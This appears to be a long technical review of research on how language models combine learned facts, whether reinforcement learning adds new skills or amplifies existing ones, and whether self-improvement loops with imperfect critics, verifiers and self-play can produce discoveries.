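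The study used models with at most 774 million weights, covered only two kinds of relationship, and didn't test RL. In real text, related facts often appear near each other without anyone arranging it, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether that could replace deliberate examples. If it can, a large model should be good at combining facts about famous entities, which writers constantly connect to other things, and bad at it for obscure ones. That would seriously limit discovery, because unnoticed connections are more likely to involve things that people rarely discuss together.

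### Running the layers twice

If a transformer fails because it can't return to its lower layers, an obvious remedy is to run the same layers again. A looped transformer does this, passing the output of the first pass to the second. It needs only one copy of each fact, because both passes use the same weights. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the questions that ordinary training had never solved:

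| Network and data | Second fact from the 5% | Both facts from the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, text based on Wikidata | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, text based on Wikidata | 74% | 62% |

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also reports success with looped networks, again after a long period of memorising. Running extra loops when the network was in use let it follow longer chains of facts, although it still struggled with the most complex questions. *DiscoLoop* (2026), however, reports that its plain looped network had the bridge ready before the second pass but often failed to use it for facts outside the two-hop training examples.

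Wang and colleagues trained their networks to predict only the answers, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the two approaches in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They created two groups of 500 entities with 5,000 facts each, and trained small networks on all 10,000 facts plus 10,000 two-hop sentences about the first group. The important test used two-hop questions about the second group, whose facts the networks had seen only one at a time.

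A standard transformer, a plain looped one and the improved design from *DiscoLoop* all scored 1.2% or less. The plain looped network may have failed because its training data had too few examples of combining facts. Each fact in the first group appeared in only two of the two-hop sentences, and doubling that to four didn't help, but the successful looped networks in other studies had about seven or more.

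Zhang and Chen therefore designed a looped network called Baton. After the first pass, Baton converts the bridge into the list of numbers it uses when the bridge's name appears in its input. The second pass can then look up the bridge much as it would any name in a sentence. One version of Baton, trained to predict only the answers, reached 99% on the second group and stayed there.

When the same version was trained to predict every token, its score rose to an average peak of 78% over six runs and then fell. Over the last 500 of the 3,000 epochs, the score averaged 49%, with individual runs between 14% and 86%. The second lookup had deteriorated, even though the networks still recalled every fact about the second group. In nearly all runs they still found the right bridge for at least 86% of the questions, and inserting the correct bridge by hand raised the score by at most 18 percentage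 points.

The decline seems to come from training the network to predict words other than the answer in two-hop sentences. Many different words could follow "the mother of Anna's", and a network that trains on every token has to learn how often each one does. In a modified form of the training, the decline disappeared when the answer was the only part of a two-hop sentence the network had to predict. Other changes to the training, including changes to weight decay, didn't prevent it. Zhang and Chen don't know how predicting the other words damages the lookup.

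This weakens the claim that more training steps are enough, since the steps after the peak removed more than a third of the ability that earlier steps had produced. A developer who tracked only performance on the training data or recall of single facts would not have noticed the loss. But the networks had only a few million weights and learned one sentence pattern, so it is unclear whether large language models lose abilities in this way.

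### Writing the bridge down

Having models write out their reasoning solves most of the problem without any new architecture. In their main experiment, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the answer to the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, both directly and with the reasoning written out. They then asked the models where the spouses in the other 243 pairs were born.

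The models answered most of these questions correctly when they could write a chain of thought, but they were at chance when they had to answer directly, even though they could recall both facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model represents Hay differently when it is about to produce her name than when it is reading it. Once the model has written "Hay", the name becomes part of its input and passes through every layer, starting with the first, as it did when the model learned her birthplace. Baton does something similar internally.

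The models could sometimes combine facts silently under easier conditions. They did so when both facts appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs, or when one fact was invented and the other was real, such as who created Python. In the experiment that mixed invented and real facts, Llama 3 8B recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored roughly 64% if it had always combined the facts it recalled. It scored about 20%, well above chance but less than a third of that maximum.

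The total failure with two invented facts may exaggerate how poorly models combine separately learned facts, because facts learned in fine-tuning may be harder to combine than facts from a model's main training. But Karmim and colleagues' models also failed, even though they learned all their facts from scratch.

Models do better with real facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested two older models on questions that require combining up to four facts. When Llama 3 8B knew all the facts needed, it answered 59% of the two-fact questions and 41% of the four-fact questions. The older GPT-J answered 44% and 19%. The models may have memorized some of these answers from text that stated them directly.

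Liu and colleagues also found signs that models don't always work through the facts in order. On three-hop and four-hop questions, they could often detect the final answer in the model's internal values at an earlier layer than the bridge. They suggest that a model first recalls many things related to the question and then selects among them. This pattern didn't appear on two-hop questions, so it doesn't refute the layer-based explanation, but that explanation may not extend to longer chains.

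The evidence on frontier models is older. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues found that the leading models answered two-hop questions about real entities considerably better with written reasoning than without, though the gap seemed to narrow as models grew. Karmim and colleagues wrote in 2026 that this weakness persists in Claude, Gemini and Mistral models, but the studies they cite date from 2024 and 2025. Today's leading models may well be better at combining facts without written reasoning, but we can't tell from these studies how much better.

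A model may benefit from reasoning without writing it out as text. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a method that trains a model's internal intermediate states directly. On two-hop questions, the method came close to the accuracy of written reasoning and took less time. It also beat other methods that don't write out their reasoning by more than 20% when the fine-tuning data contained the necessary facts.

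### Choosing which facts to join

A finished model that can recall both facts therefore combines them mostly through written reasoning, which requires no further training. This favours iteration in which a model with fixed weights makes longer attempts. More training steps help a model combine facts without writing out its reasoning mainly when the training text already contains many connected facts, or when developers change the architecture.

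Writing out intermediate steps can also sometimes get around the reversal curse. A model that can't recall Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list famous actors, recall each one's mother and look for a match. This search is practical only if the list of candidates is short enough.

But every two-hop question specifies which connection to follow, and a model making discoveries on its own would have to choose one. In Wang and colleagues' artificial world, each of the 40,000 facts ends at an entity with 20 facts of its own, so there are 800,000 two-hop chains among about 1.6 billion ordered pairs of facts. If a program picked pairs at random, as in Gwern's daydreaming loop, only about one in 2,000 would form a chain. A model that wrote down one fact and then recalled another about the entity it ends at would find a chain every time.

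Nobody had derived such chains before, but most would be dull, like the birthplace of a composer's wife, and someone would still need to pick out the few that matter. A model could also write out many of them and train on them, which would supply the connecting text that Karmim and colleagues had to add themselves. Their models needed such text for each group of people, and learning two-hop connections gave them almost no ability to follow a third hop. The amount of text would grow quickly, since the same 40,000 facts form 16 million three-hop chains.

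## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or only makes old ones reliable

A model that fails to combine two facts silently can often combine them by writing out the steps, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains this written reasoning directly. Developers use RL to make models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, or can teach it to combine skills in ways it couldn't before. There is good evidence for both views, and the outcome seems to depend mostly on what the model can do when RL begins.

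### How the reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called the verifier scores each attempt 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Most experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, say eight, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. It then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

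If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the differences are all zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is:

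1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

This is 99% when p is one half, but only 0.8% when p is 1 in 1,000. If p is zero, the problem never provides a signal, however many steps training lasts. Training on other problems can still help if it raises p on this one.

### Giving the original model more attempts

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a pass@1000 of 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. If RL raises its success rate to one in two, its score on a single attempt rises from 0.1% to 50%, which looks like a new ability. But with 10,000 attempts, the original model would have solved the problem more than 99.99% of the time. In this example, RL has only made the model more reliable at solving a problem it could already solve.

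This can be tested by giving the original model and the RL-trained one many attempts and seeing whether the original catches up. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. It used six sets of test problems to compare each model with versions trained with RL on mathematics problems.

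The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva test, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The same pattern appeared in programming and in questions about images.

A hypothetical example shows how the original model can outperform the RL version when both get many attempts. Suppose the original solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and RL raises A to 90% but reduces B to zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 3% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B at least once, while the RL version can solve only A.

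Some correct answers to mathematics problems could be lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 problems, but in less than 5% of its attempts at each. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning. The RL version also solved 25 problems this rarely, and 23 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

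Yue and colleagues found that distillation did extend what a model can solve. Training on solutions written by a stronger model gave the model ways of reasoning it had lacked. A model can therefore still learn new methods after its main training has ended. The difficulty for RL is that it has to find those methods among the model's own attempts.

This is strong evidence that RL mostly amplified existing abilities in these models. It is weaker evidence about RL in general, because the original models could often solve the problems within a few hundred tries. Amplifying existing abilities can also let a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before in any realistic number of attempts. If a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If RL only makes the single steps more reliable, raising each to 99%, the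 model completes the proof 82% of the time.

### Combining functions the model already knows

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that RL teaches new skills by combining old ones. The task uses functions that change a string of letters. For instance, if g doubles the first letter and f reverses the string, g turns "cat" into "ccat" and f(g("cat")) is "tacc". The models first learned the functions one at a time. After RL, the models could also carry out combinations that the earlier training had left out, and the ability to combine carried over to new settings.

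*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) supports this result. It took 24 string functions from the same work and added ten ways of passing results between them. The reward depended only on the final string. Models that had RL after supervised training on worked examples did substantially better on unseen combinations than those with supervised training alone.

RL can also fail to teach models to combine skills. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply chains of four string functions. With RL alone, accuracy stayed below 3% even after 80 million tokens. Models that first trained on examples of combined functions started RL at about 40% and reached about 50% by 40 million tokens. On an easier set of functions that never change the string's length, these models improved from 48% to 61%.

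*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a similarly mixed result with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The problems used arithmetic modulo 11, with scrambled symbols in place of numbers so that the model couldn't rely on familiar sums. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers then chained such problems, with each answer feeding into the next.

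When the supervised training included two-part chains, RL greatly improved the model's accuracy on chains of three to five parts. When the supervised training included only unchained problems, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The two results are compatible if RL can extend a model's ability to combine skills but needs some successful combinations to start from.

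### Three starting points for RL

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, develops this explanation. She measures two things before RL: whether the model ever produces a full solution in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each part of the solution separately. This gives three cases:

- Amplification: the model can do the parts and sometimes produces a full solution. RL makes the full solution more frequent.
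- Composition-limited: the model can do the parts but almost never puts them together. RL works only if it finds a few full solutions to reward.
- Acquisition-limited: the model lacks at least one part, and probably needs other training before RL can help.

To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each problem required two to four operations and used both kinds. She gave three small models different supervised training, followed by the same 150 steps of RL. Their success rates with one attempt, before and after RL, were:

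| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| Moving digits, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3 → 17% | 0.1 → 23% | 0.5 → 40% |
| Both operations, separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 mixed sequences | 6 → 45% | 55 → 98% | 5 → 31% |
| Both operations, then 300 mixed sequences | 75 → 99% | 96 → 99% | 19 → 87% |

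The models that had learned both operations separately performed each one almost perfectly, but before RL none of them solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts. RL did not help the two Qwen models, but it raised Gemma's score to 48%. Qu later found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which was apparently enough for RL to improve it.

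The training problems show that Gemma already had a very weak version of the ability that RL seemed to give it. This isn't visible from the test problems alone, where its pass@64 rose from zero to 50%. A model that scores zero in a finite number of attempts may still have a small chance of success, so other experiments that report "near zero before RL" may have missed similar rare successes.

Besides raising the single-attempt score, RL increased the share of test problems that Qwen3-1.7B could solve within 64 attempts. The share was 18% after 100 mixed sequences and 48% after RL. By the measure that Yue and colleagues used, RL expanded the range of problems the model could solve, at least up to 64 attempts.

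The second half of Qu's scheme has less support. Models that had learned to add 3 only as part of mixed sequences almost always failed to do that operation alone. By her measure they lacked a necessary part, yet RL raised their scores to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that testing the parts hasn't been shown to predict anything beyond what full-solution attempts predict. The evidence more securely supports the conclusion that RL needs the model to be able to solve the problems it trains on at least some of the time.

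### Separate practice and combined practice

Even when a model knows the parts, the choice of RL problems matters a great deal. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented biographies. Some questions required facts stored in the model's weights, others required facts from the prompt, and the combined questions required both. For example, to find the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor, the model might read the editor's name in the prompt and recall her partner from training.

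The researchers tested combined questions at three levels of difficulty. A question could follow a sequence of relations from the combined training questions, put known relations in a new sequence, or include a relation that no training question had used.

| Training | Seen sequence | New sequence | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Supervised, combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |
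| Supervised on separate skills, then RL on separate skills | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Supervised on separate skills, then RL on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Supervised on separate skills and combined questions together | 80% | 63% | 43% |

The model given supervised training scored 76% on new sequences of known relations but failed when a question used an unfamiliar relation. Cheng and colleagues describe its fall from 90% to 18% as evidence that supervised training memorises, but the 76% score makes that too strong as a general description. Their appendix reports about 8%, not 18%, for what appears to be the same test, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

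RL on combined questions roughly doubled the score on new relations, but only for models that had already learned both separate skills. Those models still outscored their versions without RL when each had 512 attempts per question. When a model had learned only from combined questions before RL, the version without RL caught up by about 32 attempts, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues found. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL builds new skills in models that have learned the separate skills and amplifies old ones in models that have learned only from combined questions. This fits their data, although 512 attempts may be too few to reveal very rare successes.

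RL also changed the kinds of mistakes made by the model with separate skills. Before RL, 86% of its errors were in using information from the prompt, usually early in the reasoning. After RL, 70% were in recalling stored facts, usually near the end. The model had apparently learned to connect the two sources.

RL may not have been necessary for this. Supervised training on a mixture of separate and combined questions reached 43% on new relations, not far below the 51% with RL. RL on the separate skills added only four percentage points. In this experiment, what the model was trained on mattered more than whether the training used RL.

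*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) came to much the same conclusion using operations on lists, trees and other data structures. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, to give [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for the same number of RL steps on either single operations or combined tasks, and repeated part of the experiment on models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

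RL on single operations made models better at those operations, but little or no better at tasks that combined insertions and deletions. RL on combined tasks made models better at those tasks and largely maintained or improved their performance on single operations. The gap between the two kinds of training was widest on tasks that split into branches and later merged the results. On longer problems of this type, models trained on single operations had accuracy close to zero.

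Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If a model gets one operation wrong 1% of the time, its failure rate over 30 operations can be as high as 30%, even when its practice covered exactly the situations that arise in the long task. He and colleagues prove a more general limit:

chance of failure ≤ C × error rate on single operations

C is at least the number of operations, and it grows when the combined task leads to situations that were rare during practice. For example, a model that has only inserted items into tidy lists may do badly on a list it has already changed ten times.

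*OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics. After RL on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is the main exception. It trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate moving objects, with separate training problems for effects such as rotation, gravity and a moving box. After RL, the model's programs passed every test on 60 to 70% of problems that combined two effects, up from almost none.

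They suggest that programs are easier to combine because a programmer can often merge two working pieces of code, while a mathematics problem may need a new idea about how its parts fit together. This is plausible, and it would mean that RL on separate skills is less useful the harder it is to work out how the skills connect.

### Choosing and improving strategies

RL can also improve a model by teaching it when to use a strategy it already has. In the modular arithmetic experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught some models to work forwards from the start of a problem, some to work backwards from the end, and some to do either at random. Working forwards suits problems that ask for a result, and working backwards suits those that ask for a starting number. The supervised examples had two to five operations, while the RL problems had six to nine.

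| Strategies in the supervised examples | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 25% | 51% |
| Forwards only | 57% | 58% |
| Both | 47% | 96% |

The models with both strategies learned within about 40 steps to choose the right one for each problem, then became better at carrying it out. The models with one strategy improved only on the problems it suited, if at all. None of them invented the other strategy, although it would have earned a lot of reward, so RL did not lead to a new method in this small but direct test.

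*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) describes a case that is harder to classify. The researchers used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must reach a target by doing arithmetic on a set of numbers, using each once. For instance, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16, as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on larger ones. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved 68 to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41 to 45% of those with six.

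In another run, the researchers removed every puzzle built around the pattern A / B + C, but the model still learned to use the pattern. Before RL, it could already write expressions of this form, but it very rarely used them for the right puzzles, even when given far more attempts than in training. RL could be described as amplifying an existing pattern or as adding the skill of recognising when the pattern helps. Park and colleagues don't choose between these descriptions.

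Some combinations were much harder than others. The numbers 8, 8, 3 and 3 make 24 as 8 / (3 − 8 / 3), but a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the first division before working out what comes after it. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it divided one number by an expression containing the other three, and 88% of the time when it divided one pair by the other pair.

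Something similar may happen in real mathematics. Park and colleagues studied how a model that writes machine-checkable proofs splits a proof into two parts. In 35% of the proofs from its supervised training, most of the work came in the second part. After RL, this was true of 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same problems. The model before RL was not available for comparison, so this is only suggestive evidence that RL steers models away from proofs that need more planning.

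Several teams also tested models on problems that required new methods or skills. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on mathematics problems that needed a different strategy stayed near zero after RL in most settings. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the model that had learned to combine effects still failed almost completely on new kinds of motion, such as special periodic paths. He et al. saw only modest gains on tasks that required unfamiliar skills. These results suggest that RL helps models learn new combinations much more easily than new methods.

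### What happens in longer runs

Amodei told Patel that the gains from RL are log-linear, but progress in the smaller experiments was much less regular. The model in *RL Grokking Recipe* improved suddenly at around step 200, so a shorter run would have missed most of the gain. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, RL without a warm-up was still below 3% after twice as many tokens as the successful runs. In the experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the models with one strategy levelled off at about 50 or 60%.

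Longer training can also make a model worse in some respects. In the study by Yue and colleagues, the average score with one attempt rose as RL continued, but the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. Park and colleagues reported results for their largest model from an earlier point in training because the reward later declined.

Amodei's claim is about much larger models and a much wider range of tasks, so these runs don't refute it. Qu trained models for 150 steps, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues for 500 to 1,000. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged RL, as a sign that new abilities may emerge when RL continues on hard problems. Qu also cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which RL, applied directly to partly trained models, improved scores both when the models had one attempt at a problem and when they had many. RL therefore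 doesn't always cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

The choice of problems may matter more than the number of training steps. A fixed set of problems eventually stops providing a signal, because the model solves some of them every time and never solves the rest. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL on problems with two to five operations, the same length as in the supervised examples, did not help models with one strategy solve longer problems. The backwards model's score fell from 25% to 18%, whereas RL on problems with six to nine operations raised it to 51%.

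Training on a series of gradually harder problems could take a model much further than training on any one of them. Suppose a model joins two skills correctly in one attempt out of 100. It would need about 100 million attempts to solve a problem with four such joins, far too many for RL to find a success. But RL could easily find successes on problems with one join, and if it raised the success rate to 90%, the model would solve the four-join problem 66% of the time. Each stage would amplify an ability the model already had, but the whole series would produce an ability that the original model had practically no chance of showing.

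This is the best argument that more RL steps could produce new skills. The improvement from two-part to five-part chains is a small example, in which researchers set the order of difficulty. The argument applies only when the longer problem is made of combinations of skills that the model can practise separately. It gives the model no obvious way to learn a strategy that has no easier version, which may be why the tests of new strategies went so badly.

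Most of the experiments on combining skills used models with 1 to 8 billion weights and artificial tasks. The largest models, however, have read a vast number of examples of people combining skills, so before RL they may occasionally solve problems that small models never solve. Artificial tasks let researchers know exactly which skills a solution needs and which combinations the model has seen, but nobody can separate old skills from new ones as cleanly for a model trained on much of the internet. The closest attempt here is a small test by He and colleagues, in which practice on single calls to software tools again transferred poorly to requests that needed several tools.

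## Whether a model can learn from its own random ideas

In most of the RL experiments, people chose the problems and a program could check the answers. Gwern's daydreaming loop has neither advantage. Whether a model learns anything useful from it depends mainly on the critic that filters the ideas. Good ideas are probably so rare that even a critic with a small error rate will accept more bad ideas than good ones.

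### What gets past the critic

Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good, and the critic accepts 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones. Out of a million ideas, 100 are good and 999,900 are bad. The critic accepts 90 of the good ones and about 9,999 of the bad ones, so only about 0.9% of the stored ideas are good. The general formula is:

share good = (g × a) / (g × a + (1 − g) × b)

Here g is the share of good ideas before filtering, a is the chance that the critic accepts a good idea, and b is the chance that it accepts a bad one. Generating a billion ideas instead of a million would produce a thousand times as many good ones, but good ideas would still make up 0.9% of the store.

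When good ideas are this rare, b matters far more than a. Accepting every good idea would raise the share of good ideas in the store only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Making half of the stored ideas good would require a critic that accepts no more than about one bad idea in 11,000. A proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so every stored proof is valid, however many failed attempts came before it. But it checks only validity, and most valid proofs are uninteresting.

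Using several critics in a row would help a great deal if their mistakes were unrelated. A second critic of the same quality would raise the share from 0.9% to 45%, and a third to 99%, though the three together would reject about a quarter of the good ideas. But copies of one model will probably make many of the same mistakes, so asking the same model three times would help much less.

### What happens over several rounds

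Gwern's loop uses stored ideas to make new ones, so its mistakes can spread. Suppose each new idea combines two stored ideas and is good only if both of them are. If x is the share of good ideas in the store, then x² of the new ideas are good. After the same critic has filtered them, the share is:

new share = 90x² / (1 + 89x²)

The share of good ideas starts at 0.9%, below the break-even point of 1/89 (about 1.1%), and falls to 0.7%, 0.5%, 0.2% and then 0.03% over four rounds. If the critic accepted 0.5% of bad ideas instead of 1%, the loop would start at 1.8%, above its break-even point, and climb to 5%, 34% and 96%. This is a toy model. It assumes that two good ideas always make a third, which is too optimistic, and that one bad ingredient always ruins the result, which is too pessimistic. But it shows that a small difference between critics can determine whether a loop improves or fills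 up with bad ideas.

RL uses the critic in a different way, by making accepted attempts more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does when the verifier makes mistakes. The direction of learning depends on one number:

J = share of good attempts accepted − share of bad attempts accepted

Good attempts gradually come to dominate if J is positive, and bad ones do if it is negative. The critic in the example has a J of 0.89, so by this theory RL would improve the model, even though 99% of what the critic accepts is bad. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights to write Python programs, using deliberately corrupted scores, and found that learning reversed at about J = 0, as the theory predicts.

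According to their theory, a verifier's errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. Slow learning can still be a serious problem. By their equation, a model that makes one good attempt in 10,000 would learn over a million times more slowly than one whose attempts are good half the time.

Experiments on programming suggest that RL tolerates a fair number of verifier errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average test score was 0.89 when the verifier misjudged 5% of good programs and 5% of bad ones, and 0.87 when it misjudged 30% of each. These figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied real test suites that let some faulty programs through. Training didn't make the faulty programs more common in any of three model families, but in two families it didn't eliminate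 them either.

A loop's error rates can also worsen if it runs for a long time. Training rewards whatever the critic accepts, so if the critic regularly accepts some kind of bad idea, the model will produce more of that kind, which raises b and lowers J.

### Recognising a right answer

Gwern assumes that a model can recognise a good idea more easily than it can produce one. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish this computational gap from a factual gap, such as recognising a name without being able to recall it, and an aesthetic gap, such as preferring prose without being able to write it.

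They traced the factual gap by training eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on 150 invented facts. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models saw each fact in ten wordings but never practised answering questions about it. The results differed between three phases of training:

- While the models were learning the facts, they could verify a fact before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training, and the training loss gave no sign of when it opened or closed.
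- When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models quickly lost much of their ability to produce the old ones but kept more of their ability to verify them.
- When the researchers changed the answer to a fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

The last result is a bad sign for a model that has to judge discoveries. A discovery sometimes shows that an accepted belief is wrong, and a model that accepts both the discovery and the old belief has not understood the discovery.

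The gap also exists in much larger models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games played around 2013, and it was right half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it were equally good at rejecting its own mistakes, filtering its answers would raise the share of correct ones from 50% to 87%. But if only one idea in 10,000 were good, the same filtering would raise the share of good ideas from 0.01% to only 0.07%. The gap is therefore most useful where a model already produces good answers fairly often.

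Giving the models more time to reason made no meaningful difference. Smaller versions of the models were worse judges, mostly because they were worse at rejecting false statements. A small model used as a critic would therefore tend to be weakest at rejecting false ideas, which matters most when good ideas are rare.

There is also reason to doubt that the factual gap can support discovery at all. A model can recognise the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari because its training text stated the cure. But no text states whether a new drug works, so a critic can judge the drug only by its general plausibility.

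### Whether a closed loop can produce information

The case of the new drug is an instance of a general theorem, the data processing inequality. Suppose the world, X, influences some data, D, and a training program uses only D to produce a model, Z. Then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

I(X; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. The inequality means that no amount of processing can make a model more informative about the world than the data it was trained on. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this to models that train on their own output. Randomness inside the training loop doesn't help, because the random numbers are unrelated to the world, but an outside signal such as an experimental result can. If nothing in a model's training data bears on the melting point of a new alloy, the model could guess a thousand temperatures and would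 still need a measurement to identify the right one.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to work things out. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. By the usual measures of information, AlphaZero therefore learned almost nothing by playing against itself, even though it went from making random moves to playing better than any human. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that these measures fail here because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect play from the rules and would have nothing to learn from a game.

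They propose a measure for observers with limited computing power. Take the program that describes some data most compactly, counting only programs that run within a fixed computing budget. The total length of the description has two parts:

description length = epiplexity + time-bounded entropy

Epiplexity is the length of the program, which contains the patterns the observer can learn. Time-bounded entropy is the length of everything the program fails to predict. Computation can increase either.

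Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell according to its own state and its two neighbours' states. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 produced patterns so simple that the models learned them almost at once. Rule 30 produced results that looked random, and the models learned nothing from them. With rule 54, the models improved slowly and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation, so computing something new doesn't guarantee that it will contain much for a model to learn. The researchers also warn that high epiplexity doesn't show that the patterns will be useful for any particular task.

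A model can learn a skill that nobody used in producing its data. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A mystery writer may choose the murderer first and add the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the murderer's name has to reason from the clues. In a simplified version, the researchers generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and hid part of the table. Their models learned to infer the hidden part from the sequences, which the generating program never had to do.

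The objection is therefore much stronger in some fields than in others. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a loop with a proof checker can find new theorems without new data about the world. In medicine, a loop can work out what existing results imply and suggest a cure, but somebody has to run a trial to find out whether the cure works.

### Losing rare ideas

Training a model on its own output can narrow what it produces, even when the loop has a source of good ideas. Shumailov and colleagues described this as model collapse in 2024. Suppose a model produces a certain unusual idea once in 1,000 outputs on average. A batch of 1,000 outputs then has a 37% chance of not containing it. If the next model trains only on a batch without the idea, that model and its successors may never produce it. Common ideas survive because a batch is almost certain to contain them. This is a problem for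 discovery because the loop is meant to find unusual ideas.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that models could avoid collapse if developers added model output to the original human data instead of replacing it. In the example, the unusual idea would still be in the human text for every later model to learn. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly summarises the later research as showing that a loop's stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data developers keep, and how the amount of training data changes from round to round.

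Filtering can also help. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves, for linear regression, that retraining on filtered output can improve a model in the short term. The improvement depends on the amount of data and how biased and selective the filter is. *Screening Collapse* cites other work in which a biased filter made collapse happen faster. A critic that favours familiar ideas could speed up collapse in a daydreaming loop by removing unusual ideas even sooner than chance would.

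### Models that set their own problems

Self-play is the closest researchers have come to testing the loop over many rounds. One copy of a model invents problems, another tries to solve them, and both train on the results. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the problems are about short programs that the model writes itself. A computer runs each program to make sure it works, so the loop has a reliable check that doesn't come from the model.

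*R-Zero* (2025) removes this check and uses ordinary mathematics questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the model that writes the questions receives a reward of:

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

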